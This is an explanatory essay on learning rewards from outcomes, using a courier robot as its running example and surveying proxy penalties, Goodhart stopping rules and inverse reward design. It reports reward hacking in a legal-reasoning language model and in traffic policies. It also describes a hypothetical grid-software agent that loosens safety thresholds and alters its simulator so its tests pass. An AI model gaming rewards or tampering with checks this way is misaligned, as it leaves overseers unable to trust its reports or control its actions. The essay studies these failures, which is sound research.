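If engineers can't collect the missing examples, they can lower the score wherever the log offers no support for it. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, call the accidental high scores "reward delusions". They train a second network, D, to recognise states in which the fitted score f is reliable, and use the reward

r′(s) = f(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

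The states used to fit f are D's examples of reliable states. A new policy that is learning well will revisit many good states from the log, so the states it visits should not all be treated as unreliable. Xu and Denil therefore treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture and use a training method designed for such data.

For the courier without run D, this works as intended. D flags the beds as unfamiliar, their score drops to 0, and the robot stays on clear floor, where it scores 1 per step. But this depends on ordinary scores never being negative. If the fitted score were a danger penalty, with every familiar step below 0, an unfamiliar step worth 0 would score higher than any familiar one. The score given to unfamiliar steps therefore has to be low compared with the other scores.

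Pessimism can also go into the values instead of the reward. Stanford's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a set of course slides, describes conservative Q-learning, which adds a term to the usual fitting error:

α · [average Q of actions with high estimates − average Q of actions in the data].

Minimising this term lowers high value estimates in general and raises those for logged actions, so an action keeps a high estimate only if the data support it. With a large enough α, the new policy's estimated value in the logged states, averaged over its actions, is no higher than the true value.

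However, a pessimistic robot won't discover anything better than the log contains. If the lobby had a moving walkway that no logged run used, the robot would avoid it just as it avoids the beds. Pessimism also doesn't help when a step is familiar and its score accurately predicts the wrong outcome. With run D back in the log, the beds are familiar, and their score of 2 may well be consistent with D.

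### A good prediction of the wrong outcome

With all four runs, least squares assigns 1 to a clear step and 2 to a bed step, which is exactly right for distance. Distance also looks like a reasonable proxy on this log. It orders five of the six pairs of runs as the designers do, with only D and B in the wrong order, and its correlation with intended return is 0.68.

The trained robot then chooses its own steps:

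| Policy | Distance (metres) | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clear steps | 10 | 10 |
| 10 flower-bed steps | 20 | −30 |

The second policy achieves the best possible distance, but its regret is 40. The correlation of 0.68 arises because runs differ in length, and a robot that stays up longer does better on both measures. Across single steps, the correlation is −1, because the log has only two kinds of step and the designers dislike the one that covers more ground. The data-gathering policy rarely stepped on a bed, so this conflict had little effect on its totals.

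When the fitted score diverges from the intended objective, optimising the score better makes the results worse. Playfun's paused game of Tetris is one example, and D-REX's loophole in Q*bert is another if the designer wants good play. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar divergence in a language model for legal reasoning, whose proxy reward measured surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

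A reward fitted without error can still produce the worst policy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues consider labels that compare steps by the value of the states they lead to. The fitted reward then equals the value function plus a constant. With this reward and ε = 0.01, an agent in their three-state world stays in the intermediate state whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01. A reward that included just a small share of the value function had this effect only when the goal's reward was large.

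### Staying close to the data-gathering policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation ρ with the true reward across the steps a reference policy takes. If ρ is above 0, the proxy is ρ-correlated. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

For example, in their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. But cars trained on the proxy block an on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so data from their driving doesn't show this problem.

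Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a new policy can be safe if it stays close enough to the reference policy. Write m₀ for how often the reference policy takes a given action in a given state and m for how often the new policy does. The distance between the policies is

χ² = (average of m / m₀ over the new policy's steps) − 1.

If J_r and J_f are now averages per step, σ_r and σ_f the standard deviations of the two rewards on the reference policy's steps, and π₀ the reference policy, then

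[J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)] / σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) · { [J_f(π) − J_f(π₀)] / σ_f − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) }.

The left side is the true improvement, which engineers can't measure. The part in curly brackets is the improvement on the proxy minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, and engineers can train the policy on that instead. If the policy takes a step that the reference policy never took, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

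To apply this to the courier, we have to log the fallen robot until step 10, as in the runs of fixed length. The log then has 26 clear steps, 1 bed step and 13 steps on the floor worth 0, and the correlation per step is 0.26 instead of −1. If we treat each kind of step as a single action, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Distance in 10 steps | χ² | Proxy gain minus penalty | Intended return |
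|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the log | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5.75 |
| Only clear steps | 10 | 0.54 | −0.12 | 10 |
| 1 bed step in 14, the rest clear | 10.7 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| Only bed steps | 20 | 39 | −3.5 | −30 |

The penalty rules out the disastrous policy made of bed steps, which is very far from the log because such steps are rare there. The robot mostly learns to stop falling, but it doesn't find the best policy and treads on the beds more often than before. Engineers would have to guess the strength of the penalty, because they couldn't do this calculation without ρ, which depends on the objective that nobody has written down.

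Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five problems. In the language-model problem, a large reward model served as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The numbers are true rewards, and higher is better.

| Problem | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
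| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, every proxy led to worse results than that policy. Language-model training usually penalises only differences in actions, which is enough there because each answer counts as one action. It isn't enough for insulin dosing, because a policy can give only slightly less insulin at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. These results use the best penalty strength for each problem, chosen with the true reward, so they are somewhat optimistic.

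*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Its guarantee is tighter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. For the courier policy with one bed step in 14, their formula guarantees a gain of 0.7 over ten steps, while the new one guarantees 1.4, which is the actual gain. In the paper's experiments, the method had the best worst-case results and did about as well as the others on the true reward. Averaging several reward models, which worked in the grid world, gave only a limited improvement on the language-model problem.

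Whether such a penalty works depends on how well a program recognises unfamiliar behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried one on the rewards from their study, and the policies got worse. They had trained the network that detects unfamiliar steps before training the policy and then left it unchanged, so the policy could learn to exploit the network's mistakes too. Laidlaw and colleagues keep training theirs alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues found that this was still too little training, and that more training greatly reduced the time policies spent on steps the reference policy had never taken.

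Staying close to the data-gathering policy is a drawback when that policy is bad. These experiments used reference policies chosen to be sensible, such as a model of human driving. A policy learned from a log of random motion, however, is meant to behave very differently from the log. Even with a reasonable reference policy, staying close limited improvement in the pandemic experiment, where the penalised policy closed only about a ninth of the gap to training on the true reward.

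### When to stop optimising

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy often works for a while before it fails. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language models. Early in training, high scores go with real quality, but later the model produces unfamiliar answers whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

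In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in small artificial environments with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the policy optimised the proxy harder.

Geometry can explain why training on a proxy reward may first raise the true return and then lower it. A policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which return increases. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both returns rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. Moving in the direction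 that still raises the proxy return may then lower the true return.

The proxy also rises more slowly after each such turn, which gives engineers something to watch. If they know that the angle is at most θ, they should stop when

(proxy gain from the next update) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ · (the fastest possible rate of gain).

At θ = 30°, for example, training ends when the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest possible rate. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding the fall is essential. If the real angle is larger than θ, the policy can end up as bad as it would without the rule.

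The courier example shows that the angle is hard to guess. If the robot can choose at each step between clear floor, a bed and lying still, the angle between distance and the intended objective is 136 degrees. The quickest way to increase distance then lowers the intended return from the start, so it is best not to train on distance at all. The correlation in the log was positive because it weighted each kind of step by how often the old policy took it, whereas the angle weights all three equally.

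Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a very capable agent, limiting optimisation may be the only option with a fixed objective based on outcomes. They prove that a proxy safe enough for unlimited optimisation must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, taking the easiest outcome and averaging over environments. D measures how far the required level of safety is from what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. If safety requires an average of 0.5 and an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, and a pass-or-fail label supplies at most one bit per run.

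The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, which is far from true of flower beds. A second version lets similar outcomes share a reward, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number stays very large. How much real outcomes have in common is an open question, so the bound is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. They also prove that some limited amount of optimisation, with a suitable proxy, can beat doing nothing even when the proxy contains very little information, but the proof does not establish what that amount is.

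### Refitting on the new policy's runs

The remaining remedy is to let the new policy act, record what happens and fit the score again. Stanford's slides describe a version for classifiers that recognise success. Such a classifier can be wrong about states missing from its training data, and a policy trained on its score will reach those states. Engineers can add every state the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure. Some of those states will be successes, but if each training batch contains equal numbers of both labels, the classifier should still give real successes a score of at least one half. A robot trained this way succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one that imitated the same 50 demonstrations.

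That version labels new states as failures without measuring them, but with an outcome signal, engineers can measure the new runs. Suppose the log lacks run D and the network gives beds a score of 50. The new robot heads for the beds and covers 20 metres in ten steps, and the next fit lowers the score from 50 to 2. Refitting works well on overestimates like this one because they lead the policy to the states where new data will correct them. If the network had given beds a score of 0, the robot would have avoided them, and no new run would have revealed the mistake.

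In this example, the mistake was useful. A robot that avoids the beds has an intended return of 10 and no regret. If someone adds a few runs across the beds to improve coverage, the score for a bed rises to its correct value of 2, and the regret rises to 40. The error of a fitted score f relative to the intended reward r has two parts. With d for the distance covered in a step,

r − f = (r − d) + (d − f).

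Repeated refitting on distance reduces the prediction error, d − f. It can't change r − d, which is −5 for every bed step, because neither r nor the damage to the flowers appears in the data. To change r − d, engineers need a different signal, such as a count of broken stems.

Refitting sometimes fails even when the training signal is correct. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added ten runs from the latest policy, ranked them by true return, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. McKinney and colleagues found that policies trained alongside their rewards did well, but new policies trained from scratch on the frozen rewards did not. Repeated refitting can therefore produce a good policy without producing a reward function that can train another one.

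*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original proxy and corrects it with feedback. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward performs at least as well as the reference policy. Feedback can add information about the intended objective that more odometer readings would not contain.

Designers can still make each correction only after someone notices a failure. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but can't list all possible failures in advance. They describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests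 still pass. Refitting on the number of outages would only confirm the high score, because outages did fall.

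## What must be assumed for an outcome to stand in for what people want

The trouble with the electricity grid began with the choice of outcome. The case for learning a reward from outcomes rests on four premises:

1. The outcome ranks runs as the people concerned would rank them.
2. The log contains everything those people care about, and it adds up over steps.
3. The policy that gathered the data stands in a known relation to what people want. For instance, it does better than random motion.
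4. All of this still holds for behaviour that the log does not contain.

The first three premises can fail before anyone trains a policy, while the fourth often fails once a policy optimises the score, as it did for the robot arm that learned to spin.

### Choosing the outcome means choosing the reward

The courier's designers never wrote a reward function. They logged how many metres the robot travelled, and the fit gave the same scores as a handwritten reward of 1 per metre. The fit saved them from working out how far the robot moves on each surface, but they had already decided to reward distance when they chose to measure it.

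The instrument may not measure distance. A wheel odometer counts turns of the wheel and multiplies them by its circumference, so 20 turns of a wheel with a half-metre circumference add 10 metres whether or not the robot has moved. If the wheels never slipped during the logged runs, the readings match the true distances exactly, and no test on the log can reveal a problem. But a robot pushing against a wall could spin its wheels fast enough to add 3 metres per step, so that ten steps record 30 metres, compared with 10 on clear floor. Once the log includes such runs, the fit gives spinning a score of 3, which predicts the odometer reading exactly though the robot stays in place.

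Engineers could track the robot's position with cameras instead, but then the robot could increase its measured distance by driving in circles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a common loophole, in which the agent keeps collecting reward for progress and never reaches its goal. A better measure might be the share of the route to the destination completed in each step. Circling would then earn no net reward, because the robot would lose as much progress as it gained.

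Knox and colleagues considered this measure for self-driving cars and found a different problem. One taxi service could drop every passenger halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. A passenger may prefer half a trip to none and still value it at far less than half of a complete one. Training maximises the average outcome, so an outcome can rank every pair of runs correctly and still favour the wrong policy. The first premise has to cover how much better one run is than another, as well as which is better.

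A reward function can count a crash too lightly against the progress made before it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including the one by Kendall and colleagues, and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher reward. Using distance alone as the outcome has the same fault, since a courier that falls after 5 metres scores 5 and one that never sets off scores 0.

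The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty K for each crash. Suppose a complete trip is 10 metres and crashes happen halfway. If p is the success rate at which people would be indifferent between running the robot and leaving it parked, K has to satisfy

0 = 10p + (5 − K)(1 − p).

People who accept one crash in 1,000 trips have p = 0.999, which gives K = 9,995 metres. K can't be read off an odometer, because it depends on how much risk people will accept. Knox and colleagues worked backwards from nine published reward functions to find the crash risk that would be acceptable under each. Even under the most cautious one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. Their estimate of the drunk teenagers' crash rate is rough, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

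A penalty also covers only the events that somebody thought of. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for every dish it serves. To serve faster, it might track dirt across the furniture, knock over the wine cabinet or carry on serving through a power cut. It might also serve empty dishes or split one dish into several. Better perception would not help, because the waiter doesn't misunderstand its surroundings in any of these cases. An outcome signal that counted dishes would produce the same behaviour.

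Comfort is harder still, because it has to be traded against speed. Suppose one taxi ride takes 12 minutes with five hard stops and another takes 14 minutes with none. If a passenger would accept an extra 30 seconds of travel to avoid each hard stop, the slower ride is better, but at 20 seconds the faster one is. Measuring the rides more accurately wouldn't show which trade-off the passenger would accept. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. They also point out that instruments barely register some discomfort, such as the brief fright a passenger may feel when the driver brakes late but safely.

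An outcome signal gives one number per run, so whoever chooses the signal also decides how much each affected group's interests count. For a car, the people concerned include passengers, pedestrians, other drivers, nearby residents and regulators, and Knox and colleagues expect their interests to carry different weights in different regions.

Designers often settle these questions by watching what the robot does. All eight teams in the review that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Engineers who see a courier spinning its wheels and swap the sensor do much the same. Their judgement of behaviour shapes the reward, even though they don't compare pairs of runs. Knox and colleagues also note that nobody can fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Simple tests such as the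 parked car are still useful, and engineers can apply them to a fitted score before training anything on it.

### When the outcome is nearly the objective

The first premise is much safer to assume in games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) contrasts Atari and board games, which come with a score or a clear winner, with real-world tasks, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. If the aim is to win at chess, a recorded win meets that aim, and engineers only have to work out how much each move contributed to it.

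This makes experiments in games an easy test of learning from outcomes. Even D-REX's loophole in Q*bert counted as a success.

Mathematics problems with known answers are nearly as good if the user only wants the answer. A user who wants to learn from the solution also needs the steps to be right. Leike and colleagues listed software engineering among the tasks without a ready measure. Programs can now check code against tests, but passing the tests is another chosen outcome, and it may not measure whether anyone can maintain the code.

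Leike and colleagues proposed that users judge the results, on the assumption that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. An outcome signal replaces that judgement with a measurement, so people have to define a good result in advance. They can do this in one sentence for a chess game, but a taxi ride requires a long list that will probably be incomplete.

### Preferences that no sum of step scores can express

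The second premise can fail even when the outcome signal is perfect. Suppose the courier drives down two corridors, each with a left and a right lane. People coming the other way don't mind which lane it uses, but they dislike it changing lanes between corridors, so the designers want it to use the same lane in both.

Let L₁ and R₁ be the scores for the lanes in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. The totals for keeping the lane, L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, should both be larger than the totals for changing it, L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible because the two pairs of totals have the same sum. If an instrument records 1 for keeping the lane and 0 for changing it, and all four routes are equally common in the log, least squares gives every route a total of 0.5, however many runs are logged.

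*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general version of this argument for the task "always go in the same direction". A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If two policies are best under such a reward, a policy that mixes their actions is also one of the best, so the reward can't rule out the mixture. A Markov reward also can't make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because playing rock every time would earn just as much.

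*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of runs. It finds examples of each that no Markov reward captures, and gives algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. In one example, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses, there are two states, and a policy that never leaves the first has the same return whatever it would have done in the second. Designers who care how a robot would behave in an emergency that never arises therefore can't express that preference through the robot's return.

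*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates an earlier result that a Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth requires that delaying two futures by a step multiplies the difference in their value by the discount γ and changes nothing else. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that representing a preference as a plain sum of rewards requires an additivity axiom as well as the standard four, and that without it the agent also needs a second signal that multiplies later rewards. Even the standard four axioms exclude people who regard some goals as impossible to compare or trade off, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

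The usual fix is to include more of the past in the state. If the state in the second corridor includes the lane used in the first, staying in that lane can receive a higher score. This works well when one extra fact is enough. But a preference that depends on the whole route through ten two-lane corridors would need a separate state for each of the 1,024 routes, and a log from a poor policy might contain few of them.

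Engineers could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of rewards can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies, but a log with one outcome per run gives engineers only one reward to fit. Choosing a side is simpler. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that if the goal is one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of +1 for its action and −1 for any other will always express it. "Keep left" is such a policy, and people in the corridors would accept it. For harder tasks, though, the engineers would have to know the right policy in advance.

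### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

A method's labels determine how much it relies on the third premise. A reward fitted to measured distance can be learned even from random motion, provided the log has enough coverage. Time labels require successful runs, and ranking by noise assumes that errors are random departures from mostly sensible behaviour. Both requirements are assumptions about what the data-gathering policy was good at, and watching the policy can't confirm them.

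Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for people. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

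Suppose someone walks across flower beds at every opportunity. Here are three explanations:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Trampled flowers | Always picks the best action |
| Intact flowers | Always picks the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |

All three predict the same behaviour everywhere, so further observation can't decide between them. In fact, any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result. They add that, without further assumptions, every policy a helper could follow has at least half of the largest possible regret under some possible reward.

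Preferring simpler explanations would not help a learner rule out the second one, silly as it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since a planner and a reward together determine the policy, no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. All three in the table are close to that minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

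That last step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and the measure also depends on the programming language. There is firmer support for the claim that reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation of almost the same length with the opposite goal, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell whether the person likes flowers or hates them.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, that they could not have learned from observation alone. In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong gives the example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. A learner that assumes people are always rational would conclude that the person enjoys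 being threatened.

An outcome signal is also a normative assumption. When engineers record a fall as bad, they add information that the robot's behaviour could not have shown, and they no longer have to guess whether the robot meant to fall. This is an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, but only for the outcomes that the signal covers. The courier log has no signal for damage to the flowers, so every explanation of how the robot treats the flower beds remains possible.

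Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* asks how to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any observations. Christiano considers this problem wide open. A more accurate model of the person only produces a better imitation, including the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a learner has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so the model of error is "the main affair". Existing models mostly treat error as noise added to good choices.

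Christiano accepts that this is good enough in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. It can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Most of the robot tasks and games in experiments on learned rewards are narrow, so success on them is weak evidence about broader domains.

### Reading preferences from a world people have arranged

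Several researchers have looked for existing evidence of what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If a vase in the middle of the room is still unbroken, the people there probably want it intact.

The lobby works the same way. Suppose people who didn't care about flowers would cut across a bed on one trip in ten, and that one crossing ruins it. The probability that the beds survive 50 trips would then be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If people avoid the beds, they almost certainly survive. Intact beds are therefore nearly 200 times as probable if people care about flowers as if they don't, and the odometer doesn't provide this kind of information.

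Shah and colleagues call their method reward learning by simulating the past. The robot sees one state s₀ and assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps. For a possible reward θ, the probability of that state is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), summed over every past run τ that ends in s₀.

The program picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable, with a prior that mildly favors small weights. It then adds the resulting reward to the one the designers specified, with a coefficient to balance the two.

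The method was tested in small grid worlds where the specified reward usually left something out. The table compares it with two penalties meant to discourage side effects, one for any change to the features of the room and one for making states harder to reach.

| Task | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
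| Don't break a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Collect apples, with no stated reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Don't break a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the train task, the penalty for change led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple task, simulating the past worked because apples don't get into a basket by themselves.

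The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice would never have passed the distant vase, so finding it intact is no evidence of what she wanted. The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the routes it then considered went past the vase. Oddly, the method also inferred that Alice disliked batteries because one was missing, though this inference did no harm in the test. When the assumed T was too long, the robot underrated the apples, because collecting only two in 100 steps suggests little desire for them.

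This method relies on people to arrange the room, write the features that the reward may use, and specify a reward to add to the inferred one. Shah and colleagues also gave the program the rules of the environment and assumed that Alice usually picks better actions over worse ones. The no-free-lunch result still applies to that last assumption, because if Alice wanted broken vases but always chose badly, she would leave the room in the same state. Some preferences also leave no trace of effort, because people want things they didn't have to produce, such as oxygen in the air.

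*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with too many states to list. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, uses exploration data, mostly from random motion, to learn features and how to run the environment backwards. To infer preferences from the observed state, it simulates possible pasts from that state, then simulates forwards under the current reward, and adjusts the reward until the two simulations look alike.

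Lindner and colleagues took the states in these tests from a policy trained on the true reward, not from anything a person had arranged. Such states are a much less noisy source than a real room. The table gives each method's average true return when it received ten states. The averaging method simply rewards states that resemble the ones it was given. GAIL, the imitation method, was also given the actions.

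| Task | Policy that supplied the states | Deep RLSP | Averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, runs end at a fall | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, penalty for a fall | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Averaging did as well or better on most of the running and hopping tasks, so a single snapshot of a running cheetah apparently contains most of the information needed to learn running. Simulating the past helped more with an unusual skill, balancing on the front leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from one state. The two Hopper rows show the same policies under different rules for ending an episode. Deep RLSP's robot hopped but often fell, while GAIL's stood still or toppled slowly, so which looked better depended on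 the rule.

Lindner and colleagues note that their model has only one person shaping a room, while real rooms are shaped by many people at once. A room may also be messy only because its owner has been too busy to tidy it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A written reward can itself be evidence of what its author wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the places they have in mind. In symbols,

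P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · J),

where J is the average true return of the robot that the written reward produces in those places, and β is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the courier's designers gave a clear step a score of 1 and a bed step a score of 2. The true score for a bed step could be −3, 0 or 2, all equally likely beforehand, and the designers chose from the same three numbers. For simplicity, assume the robot always takes the ten highest-scoring steps, with β = 0.1.

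| Possible true score for a bed | Probability if the designers' lobby had no beds | Probability if it had beds |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 33% | 1% |
| 0 | 33% | 21% |
| 2 | 33% | 78% |

In a lobby without beds, the robot behaves the same way under all three numbers, so the designers' choice of 2 is no evidence of what they want it to do around beds. A robot that avoids risk would then stay off any beds it met later. If the lobby had contained beds, the robot would have gone straight over them with the number set to 2, so designers who chose 2 probably wanted that.

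Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training map has grass, dirt and a target, and the test map adds lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally drove through the lava, while one that combined this inference with caution went around it. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched gave different readings of which squares were the target, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

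Engineers could interpret their choice of outcome in the same way. If they chose distance with empty lobbies in mind, their choice is no evidence of whether they care about flowers. But if they had looked through a log that included run D and still chose distance, the calculation would count this as approval of what happened to the flower beds, even if they hadn't thought about them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and picks a written one that nearly optimises it. The method also needs a record of the places the designer considered, a list of possible true rewards and an estimate of the designer's skill.

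### Filling in a partial goal

Armstrong's *Goal completion* combines an incomplete reward with examples of people doing the task. In its example, a rocket has to carry a passenger to a space station and stop there. The program gets a stated reward of −1 per turn and sees runs by human pilots, which Armstrong assumes to be flawless. It isn't told that an acceleration of 2 is uncomfortable and carries a penalty of 10, or that an acceleration of 3 kills the passenger and carries a penalty of 1,000.

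The follow-up *Goal completion* post on algorithms sketches how a program might find the missing penalty for discomfort. In a version where the station is 36 squares away and lethal accelerations are impossible, the best trip under the stated reward takes 9 turns. The pilots take 12 because they never accelerate by more than 1. The program looks for a feature that explains the difference, such as "accelerates by 2", adds it to the reward and plans again. It repeats these steps until its plan matches the pilots' runs. It needs a short list of plausible features, because a feature that recorded every difference would fit these runs perfectly but fail in other situations.

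The pilots' runs show that discomfort matters, but not how much. Replacing one acceleration of 2 with two of 1 adds at most one turn, so any penalty above 1 would produce the same runs. The pilots also never accelerate by 3, so their runs can't show how much worse death is than discomfort. Armstrong suggests adding runs from emergencies, such as an urgent delivery of medical supplies, in which people might accept discomfort but not death.

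A commenter objected that the program would also copy habits. If pilots spend ten turns on a paper checklist before take-off, the program might assign value to waiting and sit still for ten turns without checking anything. Armstrong agreed that separating noise from performance was the next step. He thought a program that treated some biases as values would waste effort but might not do terrible harm. The follow-up post suggests showing people each candidate feature before adding it to the reward.

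Goal completion uses a partial goal, skilled human runs, a list of features and sometimes a person to check them. For the courier, a few runs with a person at the controls would reveal a gap, because the person would cover 10 metres when 20 were possible. Someone would still have to say whether the person was protecting the flowers or keeping mud off the wheels.
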